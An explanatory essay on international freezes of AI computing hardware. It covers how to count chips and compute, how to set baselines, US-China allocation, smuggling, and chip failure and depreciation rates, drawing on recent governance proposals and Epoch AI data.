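# Freezes on AI hardware: telling permitted replacement from prohibited expansion

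## What a freeze on AI hardware would hold still

A hardware freeze is a rule that holds the stock of AI computing hardware at or below a declared level. It is meant to slow the growth of AI by limiting the machines that build and run it. No international freeze was in force in early December 2026. By then, researchers had drafted agreements that would control AI hardware in other ways, and two of the largest AI companies had published plans for slowing development that would place few limits on hardware.

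Machines fail, so a freeze that banned all new equipment would shrink the stock every year. To keep the stock constant, a freeze has to let owners replace what breaks. It then needs a test that separates replacement, which leaves the counted stock no larger, from expansion, which increases it, and that test is harder to write than it looks.

### From chip to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first designed to draw images for video games. GPUs also suit AI because both tasks consist of many simple multiplications that can run at the same time. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a rival design made for AI from the start.

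Manufacturers mount several chips, often eight, in a server, a box that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Operators wire servers together into a cluster so that thousands of chips can work on one job, and house the cluster in a data centre, a building with a large power supply and a lot of cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, equates a 10-megawatt site with roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about a kilowatt per chip.

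The chips do two kinds of work. In training, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the model answers questions or carries out tasks for users. Most AI chips can do both, so an inspector who counts the chips in a building still does not know whether they are serving customers or training a successor. (Some researchers would fill the gaps in a frozen stock with chips that can only do inference.)

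Progress in AI also depends on data and on algorithms, the methods by which models learn. Governments can hardly count algorithms, which fit in a file and can be emailed across a border. Chips are easier to count because they are bulky and expensive, they use a lot of power, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks in the supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside those chips.

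Although the chips are easier to count, existing counts don't identify every owner. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which put the world's frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining three million or more belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

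### The units

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and a FLOP count gives the total arithmetic in a computation. FLOP/s is a rate: how many such operations a chip or cluster does each second. The two are easy to confuse, and a good deal hangs on the difference. They are related like this:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds × share of the rated speed achieved

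The H100-equivalent is a common unit for comparing the computing power of different chips. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, meaning that the chip stores each number in 16 binary digits. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) give 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run as examples of thresholds that regulators discuss. The cluster threshold is equal to about 101,000 H100s. A cluster of that size, running at its full rated speed, would finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 28 hours. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of rated speed.

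United States export rules use another measure, total processing performance or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100's TPP at 16-bit precision is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP in both formats, so its maker gains nothing by quoting one rather than the other.

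All of these units describe only arithmetic speed. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that a chip can sit idle waiting for data from memory, and that large training runs depend on how fast chips exchange data. They still prefer FLOP and FLOP/s as the trigger for a rule because they consider the alternatives too complicated and variable to give a clear line.

### Five hundred chips out, five hundred in

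Suppose a data centre under a freeze has 10,000 H100s and 500 of them fail. The operator removes the failed chips and installs 500 of a newer model, each two and a half times as fast. Does this count as replacement or expansion?

The site still has 10,000 chips, so by chip count this is replacement. By computing capacity it is expansion, because the site now has 10,750 H100-equivalents (9,500 old chips plus 500 × 2.5), a rise of 7.5 per cent. Only 200 of the new chips would have been needed to restore the lost capacity. After twenty such swaps, each retiring 500 of the original chips, the site would hold 25,000 H100-equivalents without its chip count ever having passed 10,000.

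An honest operator replacing dead chips may find only faster ones on sale, because makers stop producing old models. A freeze on the number of chips would let this operator's site grow to two and a half times its original capacity, while a freeze on capacity would leave 300 slots empty after the first swap. Neither result is absurd, and if a treaty said only "replacement is permitted", both sides could claim to have complied.

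### Five measures that go by the name of a freeze

People use the word "freeze" for at least five measures, and the puzzle of the 500 chips arises in only three of them.

In the strict sense, a hardware freeze is a cap on the installed stock of chips. Chips fail and owners want to replace them, so inspectors have to decide how much of each delivery is replacement.

A halt to chip production acts earlier in the supply chain. If the halt is total, nobody has to judge replacements once stored chips run out, and the number of working chips falls as old ones fail. Few chip owners would accept that for long. If negotiators let factories make spares, they need a rule on how many, which models and for whom, so they still have to separate replacement from expansion, but at the factory rather than the data centre.

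A ban on new sites lets existing data centres keep operating but stops anyone from opening another. Some governments have considered data-centre moratoria of this kind. Such a ban needs a rule on replacing buildings, covering cases such as an operator rebuilding after a fire or closing an old hall and opening a larger one next door. Unless the ban also covers equipment, the operator in the example can replace all 10,000 chips in the same building.

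Unlike a hardware freeze, a cap on the size of training runs limits total FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is the same on old chips and new ones. At full rated speed, the site in the example would reach it in about 28 hours before the swap and 26 hours after. The inspector has to know what the chips are computing but doesn't have to decide whether the new ones are replacements.

A limit on model capability is even less directly tied to hardware. It forbids models that can do certain things or score above some level on a test, regardless of which machines produced them.

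A cap on training runs would avoid the trouble that replacement causes, but inspectors would have to see inside the computation, where trade secrets are. Under a stock cap, they only have to count the hardware. But a stock cap freezes less than its name suggests, because it limits the rate of computation and not how long it continues. The same 10,000 H100s, running for 90 days at full rated speed, would do about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At half that speed, they would still do 38 times the 10^24 FLOP limit.

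### Who has proposed what

Almost none of the detailed proposals would cap the installed stock of AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found caps on chip production in two. Their list of measures does not include a cap on the installed stock.

One of the two comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that stops such development until it is safe, possibly for decades. Coalition members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs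 between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. The ceiling is low by current standards. It would have prohibited the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. They concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They would also restrict some AI research, because they expect better algorithms to keep making models at any given scale more capable.

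Their plan monitors hardware to check compliance with the training limits. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, the coalition would track new ones from the factory, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. This threshold makes sense given the training limits, because 16 H100s at full rated speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about a week to reach 10^22.

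These rules govern where chips are and what they do, but not how many there may be in total, so a monitored site could take in its 500 faster chips without any change to the limit on training. However, Koopmanschap and Barten count the draft as one of the two proposals with production caps, and on their reading it would halt production at any factory that the coalition could not track. Replacement could also bring a small laboratory under monitoring. If it swapped 16 H100s for 16 chips two and a half times as fast, it would own 40 H100-equivalents and would have to move them into a monitored facility.

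The other proposal with production caps is the "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include the founder of the campaign group PauseAI. It too is meant to stop training runs above a threshold, which an expert panel would revise as algorithms improve. The paper sorts the tools into three groups. Technical controls are built into the chip, such as a limit on FLOP or a licence without which the chip stops working. Traceability means registries of chips and identity checks on buyers. Regulation covers export controls and production quotas. The quotas are the part closest to a hardware freeze. A quota equal to the number of chips that fail each year would keep the number of chips in the world constant, and a higher one would let it grow. Even if the number stayed constant, total computing capacity would rise if the new chips were faster.

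The best-known recent proposals move away from hardware. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he considered two ways to carry out the fifth principle: limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or barring models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He favoured the second, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* confirms. Even the limit on computing power would have restricted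 only how companies use their chips, so they could still have owned more.

Amodei's plan addresses chips as a matter of foreign policy. Diario TI reports that he wants export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, names three bills that Amodei backs: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Export controls restrict who can get chips, but they don't limit how many the United States may install.

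OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, does not mention chips or computing power. The company wants evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold. It prefers to measure capability by perplexity, which A News explains as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would also limit capability. According to the news site Common Dreams, the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. The same article reports an objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how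 dangerous a given model might become. If they are right, that is a reason to reconsider limits on hardware, which inspectors can count.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also defines pacing by capability, as controlling when developers reach a given level of AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) deals more directly with hardware. It proposes that companies log their GPU-hours and move a share of them away from research that makes models more capable. In its example, that research falls from 66 per cent of a company's computing to 20 per cent. Because the rule limits shares, it needs no test for replacement, but it also doesn't limit total computing capacity. If the company's capacity grew to 3.3 times its old level, 20 per cent of it would supply as much capabilities research as 66 per cent did before.

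## The baseline: what is counted, in what unit, for whom and from what date

Whether 500 new chips count as replacement or expansion depends on the baseline, the declared stock against which inspectors judge every later change. Negotiators have to decide which chips to include, how to measure them, who holds the allowance and on which day the count applies, and each decision can change the total by far more than 500 chips.

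The example from here on is one site with 10,000 H100s, all installed and working on the baseline date. A single company owns the chips and has reported them to the body that checks the freeze, which makes the site a declared facility.

### Which chips count

If the company also has 300 H100s in a storeroom, 200 on a lorry and 1,000 on order, it could argue for any baseline between 10,000 and 11,500 chips.

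The 300 chips in the storeroom should count, and so should any switched-off chips in the racks. An operator can turn on an idle chip in minutes. If idle chips were exempt, the company could fill a spare hall with new ones and leave them off until it wanted them. Stored chips take longer to bring into use, though the delay has been shrinking. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and was down to weeks by late that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

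Two companies might list the 200 chips on the lorry, or neither might. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is often a firm that assembles servers for somebody else. Listing every chip by serial number, at its physical location on the baseline date, would settle most such cases. The list should include makers' unsold stock. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 at $21 billion, about 30 per cent of its recent quarterly sales. If the list left those chips out, they could appear in a data centre a month later with papers showing that Nvidia built them before the freeze.

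Orders should stay out. A company can place an order to enlarge its baseline and cancel it afterwards, and orders fall through even when nobody is gaming a treaty. Press reports in January 2025 had Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta each ordering at least $10 billion of racks with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Buyers cancelled or delayed at least some of those orders, Epoch AI notes, because the racks had heating problems. (Half-built sites waiting for their chips are a harder case, since their owners have already spent real money on them.)

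Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to get from delivery to operation, about 16 million were working by then, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. A freeze whose baseline counted delivered chips would therefore let owners switch on another four to eight million H100-equivalents without exceeding it.

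A treaty also needs a list of chip models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer GPUs and ordinary processors, without settling whether those could be used to break an agreement. Tesla runs most of its AI on custom chips inside its cars, where a data-centre inspector would not see them.

### The same site in different units

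The table gives the example site's baseline in each unit that a treaty might use. The memory and link speeds are for the standard server version of the H100. The power figures come from Epoch AI, and the price is based on Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for 16 chips.

| Unit | One H100 | The site |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 10,000 |
| Arithmetic speed at 16 bits | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100-equivalents |
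| Total processing performance (TPP) | 15,824 | about 158 million |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 800 terabytes |
| Links to neighbouring chips | 900 gigabytes per second | 9 million gigabytes per second |
| Power, chips alone | 700 watts | 7 megawatts |
| Power, all computing equipment | 1,472 watts | 14.7 megawatts |
| Price in 2025 | about $31,000 | about $310 million |

A chip count is the easiest to check, but it doesn't measure speed, as the example of the 500 faster chips showed. The speed gap between chip models can be wider than in that example. In Epoch AI's sales data, 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips amount to 46,554 H100-equivalents.

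H100-equivalents and TPP both deal with that problem, provided everyone uses the same number format. The table uses 16-bit precision, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit because leading developers now widely use it. Epoch says the choice seldom matters. It could matter for a chip with no 8-bit mode, which might count for half as much under the 8-bit convention as under the 16-bit one.

Both units measure only arithmetic, so Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed usually limits performance. Inference often depends more on memory. Nvidia's H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed but has more memory, so an owner who replaced each H100 with an H200 could serve more users without any change in TPP.

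A limit on memory would catch that swap, but not a switch to a faster processor with the same memory. Link speed is even less suitable as the main unit, because an operator can change it by rewiring the building. A thousand extra chips on slow connections would add little to total bandwidth, but the operator could still use them to answer customers' questions.

Electrical power has the advantage that inspectors can measure it from outside the building, but they would first have to agree where to put the meter. The example site's chips have a combined rating of 7 megawatts, which rises to 14.7 with the rest of the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent, going by Epoch AI's figures for large sites, bringing the whole facility to about 18 to 22 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s falls between the figures for the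 chips alone and for all the computing equipment. Actual consumption is typically only 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

A baseline measured in power also fails to capture gains in chip efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, needs 2,080 watts with its supporting equipment, and counts roughly 100,000 Blackwells at one Texas site as 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. The example site could replace all its chips with about 7,080 B200s and stay within 14.7 megawatts. At that rate, its computing capacity would rise by 77 per cent, to 17,700 H100-equivalents.

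Money is the worst unit because the same sum buys different amounts of hardware depending on the buyer and the year. The largest buyers pay 5 to 10 per cent less for Nvidia's servers than smaller cloud companies do, and Google gets its own TPUs at close to the suppliers' price. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If that continued, $310 million would buy 2.2 times as much computing capacity after three years.

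The best choice is probably to set the limit in H100-equivalents or TPP, fix the number format, and use serial numbers and power readings as checks. The example site would then have a ceiling of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors who found its computing equipment drawing 20 megawatts would know something was wrong.

### Site, company, country or world

Now suppose the company moves 5,000 of its 10,000 chips to a new building 50 kilometres away, without buying any more. Under a cap on each site, the new building has a baseline of zero, so all 5,000 chips count as expansion. A cap on the company would allow the move. If the new building is across a border, the company's total and the world's total stay the same, but one country is now 5,000 chips under its baseline and the other is 5,000 over.

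Inspectors would prefer a site cap, because they can count the chips in a building. But they need to know where a site ends. Epoch AI treats several buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart) and share a hardware owner or an operator, even if they are not on the same network. If a treaty used that definition, our company could spread its 10,000 chips across two buildings nine kilometres apart and they would still count as one site.

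A cap on each company's chips has to specify whether it covers the chips a company owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million. Both own very little of that hardware. A cap on owners would bind the cloud companies first, and their customers could keep using more chips as long as there were chips to rent. Ownership can also be unclear, because outside investors own part of Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre that Epoch attributes to Elon Musk's xAI. xAI has since merged with SpaceX, which raises the question of whether a company can enlarge its baseline by buying another.

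Governments sign treaties, so a country cap is the most likely form. It could count chips by location or by owner. Epoch AI lists DayOne Nusajaya, a 473-megawatt site in the Malaysian state of Johor, among the five largest in the world by power. Its chips would be in Malaysia's baseline if counted by location, and in that of the owner's home country if counted by owner. In the second case, Malaysia would have to admit inspectors to a site counted in another country's baseline. Location seems the better rule for a country cap, because the government that controls the territory can give inspectors access.

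A single world cap needs none of these boundaries, and moving chips would never breach it. But if a chip fails in Ohio, a world cap doesn't settle whether its owner may replace it or a buyer in Shanghai may add one instead, so governments would end up dividing the total among themselves anyway. They would probably need site lists for the inspectors and country totals for the treaty, with each country free to let its companies trade allowances.

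### A date in the future or in the past

If governments announce in January that they will freeze whatever exists on 30 June, every chip that owners add in those six months becomes a permanent entitlement. Even if nobody rushed to buy, the stock would grow substantially before the freeze. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that pace, it grows almost 10 per cent a month and 73 per cent in half a year.

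Supply would limit the rush to buy chips, since factories can't double their output in a few weeks. But companies could bid for chipmakers' existing stock, bring deliveries forward and keep old chips they would otherwise have scrapped. The companies with the most cash would have the largest baselines.

A baseline date in the past removes the incentive to stockpile, because chips bought now would not raise the limit. But it is hard to prove who had what on that date. Suppose the example site had 7,000 chips on 30 June and has 10,000 now, and a December treaty takes 30 June as its baseline. The company must remove or seal 3,000 chips that it bought legally. If it replies that 2,000 of them arrived on 29 June and were still in their crates, inspectors have only delivery notes to check this against. Such records can be badly wrong. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company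 in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia.

Small changes in the baseline date can substantially change how much hardware a freeze allows. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, cumulative sales rose from about 16 million H100-equivalents to about 20 million, a difference equal to 400 of our example sites. The effect can be even larger for a single company. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI used 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so a baseline from that date would have left it with 22 per cent of what it was using a year later.

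Governments could avoid most of this by freezing the stock on the day they announce the freeze, without notice, and then giving owners a few months to document what they held. The crates would still be there to inspect. This works only if the date stays secret, and negotiations between two large governments over something worth hundreds of billions of dollars tend to leak.

### How well anyone knows the present stock

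Koopmanschap and Barten give a census figure of 20.2 million chips, but Epoch AI's figure is in H100-equivalents, so it differs from the number of physical chips. CoreWeave, for example, had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 852,000 H100-equivalents. The 15.7 million "chips" with a known owner are presumably also H100-equivalents, since they come from the same data.

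Their other figure, that identified facilities house 15 per cent of the total, is out of date. It probably goes back to November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 13 large American sites, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. By the end of March 2026, Epoch AI could locate 5.2 million of 20.2 million, or 26 per cent. By September, coverage had reached an estimated 44 per cent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is quick progress for an institute working from satellite images and building permits, but more than half of the world's AI computing power is still in places Epoch hasn't identified.

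Owners are easier to trace than buildings because a few companies buy most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could also trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is a small number compared with 20 million, but far more than the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

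The totals are uncertain. In Epoch AI's sales estimates, the top of most 90 per cent intervals is about twice the bottom. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia's chips and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. It makes no explicit allowance for retired chips, arguing that retirements matter little while the stock is growing so fast. That argument would not hold in a freeze, because the stock would stop growing and uncounted retirements would become a steadily larger source of error.

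The figures also describe the end of 2025. Epoch AI suggests, based on capital spending, that the stock is growing two to three times a year, which would bring it to between 40 and 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. No treaty could use a range that wide as its baseline. Negotiators would need compulsory declarations from chip owners and makers, and could use estimates like Epoch's to spot declarations that look too low or too high.

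### The American lead and who should keep it

A freeze at present levels would preserve a very unequal distribution of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and reports that their share had been falling. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also found that the United States had most of the world's AI supercomputer performance, with China second.

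The 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the 1.12 million that China got through official channels gives about 1.8 million, or about an eighth of the five hyperscalers' 14.3 million. Including other American owners would widen the gap, and counting the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent would narrow it.

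The table shows what different rules would do to those two figures, in millions of H100-equivalents. The four-to-one ratio is only an illustration.

| Rule | American ceiling | Chinese ceiling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 14.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 |
| Equal ceilings at the American level | 14.3 | 14.3 | 28.6 |
| Equal ceilings, combined total unchanged | 8.05 | 8.05 | 16.1 |
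| Four-to-one ratio, combined total unchanged | 12.9 | 3.2 | 16.1 |

The case for freezing hardware at present levels is that it requires the least of every party. Nobody has to scrap working machines, nobody gets to build new ones, and the parties only have to agree on a count. But Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China would refuse. According to the text introducing the essay, China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI "that puts them permanently in second place". Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal.

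A reasonable reply in defense of the status quo is that China's share has been falling, so it might do better by freezing the gap now than by waiting. The gap is about 12.5 million H100-equivalents today and would be 37.5 million if both countries tripled their stocks. Whether Beijing agrees depends on what it expects from its own industry. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. If Beijing expects Huawei to keep improving, it has good reason to refuse a treaty that forbids it from installing the improved chips. Goldstein and Salib object to a *permanent* second place, so an expiry date might help. It would also give both sides a reason to build chip factories in the meantime.

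The gap between American and Chinese models looks much smaller than the gap in hardware. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An American negotiator could cite this as proof that China can live with fewer chips. A Chinese negotiator could answer that a freeze would turn a six-month lead in models into a fixed eight-to-one advantage in the hardware used to make them. I find the Chinese argument stronger for a long freeze, because years of extra computation add up, and the American argument stronger for a short one.

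Equal ceilings would remove the complaint about second place, but they would either allow a large expansion or require one side to make large cuts. If both countries were capped at the American level, China could add 12.5 million H100-equivalents. To keep the combined total unchanged, American companies would have to give up more than six million, which is more than Google owns. Scher and colleagues achieve a kind of equality with less sacrifice by setting the same limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run for everyone, however many chips they have. Even so, they list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement.

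The remaining option is a negotiated ratio, like the one the naval powers adopted for battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. At four to one in America's favour, American companies would lose about 10 per cent of their capacity and China could increase its own by almost 80 per cent. No principle favours four to one over six to one or two to one, so the ratio would depend on bargaining, and perhaps on threats of the kind that Goldstein and Salib have in mind.

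Both sides would still have to agree on a baseline. The present ratio is between about five to one and about ten to one, depending on how many chips were smuggled in. China could raise its baseline by declaring those chips, but that would give evidence to American prosecutors, who are pursuing people accused of shipping them. A 2026 indictment accuses employees of the server maker SuperMicro of sending at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China. If Washington credited the smuggled chips, it would be rewarding violations of its own export rules. Without some form of amnesty, China's official baseline would leave out several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that are very probably running.

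## Wear, failure and obsolescence: how much replacement a freeze would need

Chips start dropping out of a treaty's baseline as soon as it is set, and the number that drop out each year determines how many new ones a freeze has to let in. Some of these chips are dead or faulty, but owners retire many others that work as well as when they were new because they cost more to run than the latest model.

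### Dead, faulty or merely old

Lablup (2026), in *From Detection to Recovery*, followed 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs through 55 days of training in late 2025. One GPU swapped defective memory rows for spares, slowly at first and then faster, until it had swapped 254. It reported no error, but eventually the server could no longer detect it, and engineers replaced the GPU.

Most faults don't require replacing hardware. Nvidia's driver gives each kind of fault a code, and Nvidia publishes a remedy for each code. Ten of the failures in Lablup's cluster came with codes, and in every case the listed remedy was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server.

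When an AI server fails, the faulty part may not be the chip. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI machines. When monitoring software detects a problem, it takes the machine offline for hours of stress tests. A diagnostic model then identifies the likely faulty parts among more than 100 replaceable ones, a technician works on them, and the machine goes back for testing. Unplugging a single part and plugging it back in fixes many failures. Because one failed part can stop a server with eight working GPUs, a freeze should leave owners free to replace cables, fans and power supplies.

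Some chips keep running but do their work badly. A slow chip holds up all the others in a training run, because they exchange results at every step. Lablup's operators repeatedly excluded two servers from training for this reason. An operator could still use a slow chip to answer customers' questions, so replacing it is desirable but not strictly necessary. The case for scrapping a damaged chip is much stronger if it returns wrong results without warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models.

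Fortune (2026) defines equipment as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers the cost of buying, running and financing it. A chip can become obsolete without any physical change if better chips elsewhere push down the price of computing. According to Epoch AI's figures, a B200 with its supporting equipment uses about 43 per cent less electricity than an H100 for the same arithmetic.

If a freeze let owners replace chips for this reason, the owner of the example site could soon claim that all 10,000 of its H100s qualified. As with the earlier swaps, a limit on the number of chips would let the site's capacity grow to two and a half times the baseline, and the owner could replace the chips again when the next generation arrived. Under a limit on capacity, the owner could install only 4,000 B200s, which would do the same amount of computing with 8.3 megawatts instead of 14.7. Hardware progress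 would therefore still make the site's computing cheaper.

Obsolete chips also keep working for new owners. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that data centres phase out many of their GPUs about every three years, putting millions on the second-hand market each time. It describes running LLaMA-70B, one of Meta's language models, on cast-off GPUs costing $60. If the example site sold its H100s after replacing them, both the old and new chips would be running. Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that obsolete chips were taken out of use, which isn't necessary for chips that have failed.

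### An interruption is not a scrapped chip

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, including 148 caused by faulty GPUs and 72 by faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. (The paper gives the 148 as 30.1 per cent of the total, but it is 35.3 per cent.) These 220 faults equal 1.34 per cent of the number of chips over 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year.

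However, this rate measures interruptions rather than chip deaths. A GPU hang that stops the job counts as an interruption even if the GPU works again after a reset, and the same chip can cause several interruptions. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the rest.

Wen and colleagues cite estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 15 to 18 minutes, while Lablup cites an estimate of one about every 30 minutes. If every failure killed a chip, the cluster would lose 18 to 35 per cent of its GPUs a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) quotes an IBM figure of 2 to 5 per cent of hardware failing each *month*, but many of those failures led to repairs by the vendor.

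Lablup's own cluster shows how far apart failure and replacement rates can be. Its 504 GPUs had 13 hardware failures in 55 days, equivalent to 17 per cent of the chips a year, though two servers accounted for five of the ten failures that had codes. Lablup describes replacing only one GPU, which had failing memory. That is equivalent to 1.3 per cent a year, but a single chip is far too few to establish a rate.

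A longer study points to an even lower figure. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined 848 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The GPUs were from the generation before the H100. Over 855 days, they logged 63,253 errors, about 75 per chip. But only six chips had the kind of uncorrectable memory error that, the researchers believe, probably led staff to replace them. That implies a replacement rate of about 0.3 per cent a year. This may be too low for AI data centres, because other faults could also have led to replacements and Delta's GPUs were only 40 to 51 per cent utilised on average, compared with over 99 per cent for Lablup's during stable training.

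Older data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, give a higher rate. Of the 19,319 Titan GPUs analysed in *SSH-Net* (2026), 1,127 lost contact with their server and 3,093 had serious memory errors. Together these make up 22 per cent of the GPUs, or roughly 3.5 per cent a year over seven years. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, uses a loss rate of 30 per cent a year, citing an average of 2.8 years before failure for Titan's GPUs. At that rate, only about one GPU in eight would have got through seven years without a failure, whereas nearly four in five had none in the *SSH-Net* data. The 2.8 years is probably an average over only the GPUs that failed.

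Chips therefore probably fail permanently at a rate closer to 2 per cent a year than to 9, at least in their first few years. The oldest H100s are only about four years old, so any failure rate for later years is still a guess.

### How long owners keep their chips

If 2 per cent of chips died each year, the average chip would last 50 years, but nobody plans to keep one that long. Companies spread the cost of a chip over an assumed useful life, and this number is now publicly disputed because it affects their profits. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its assumed life is four years and $5,000 if it is eight.

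Amazon extended the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to theCUBE Research, and the three biggest cloud companies later settled on six. Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge* reports that in 2025 Meta extended its assumed life to 5.5 years, while Amazon cut its own from six years back to five, at a cost of $889 million in nine months. The longer lives added $2.6 billion to Meta's 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*.

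In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, accused these companies of inflating their profits by understating depreciation. He argued that Nvidia's product cycle is two to three years, and estimated that the understatement would total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips stay useful that long, National Law Review reports. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on 18 November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal responds that an old chip can work perfectly well without earning enough to justify its book value.

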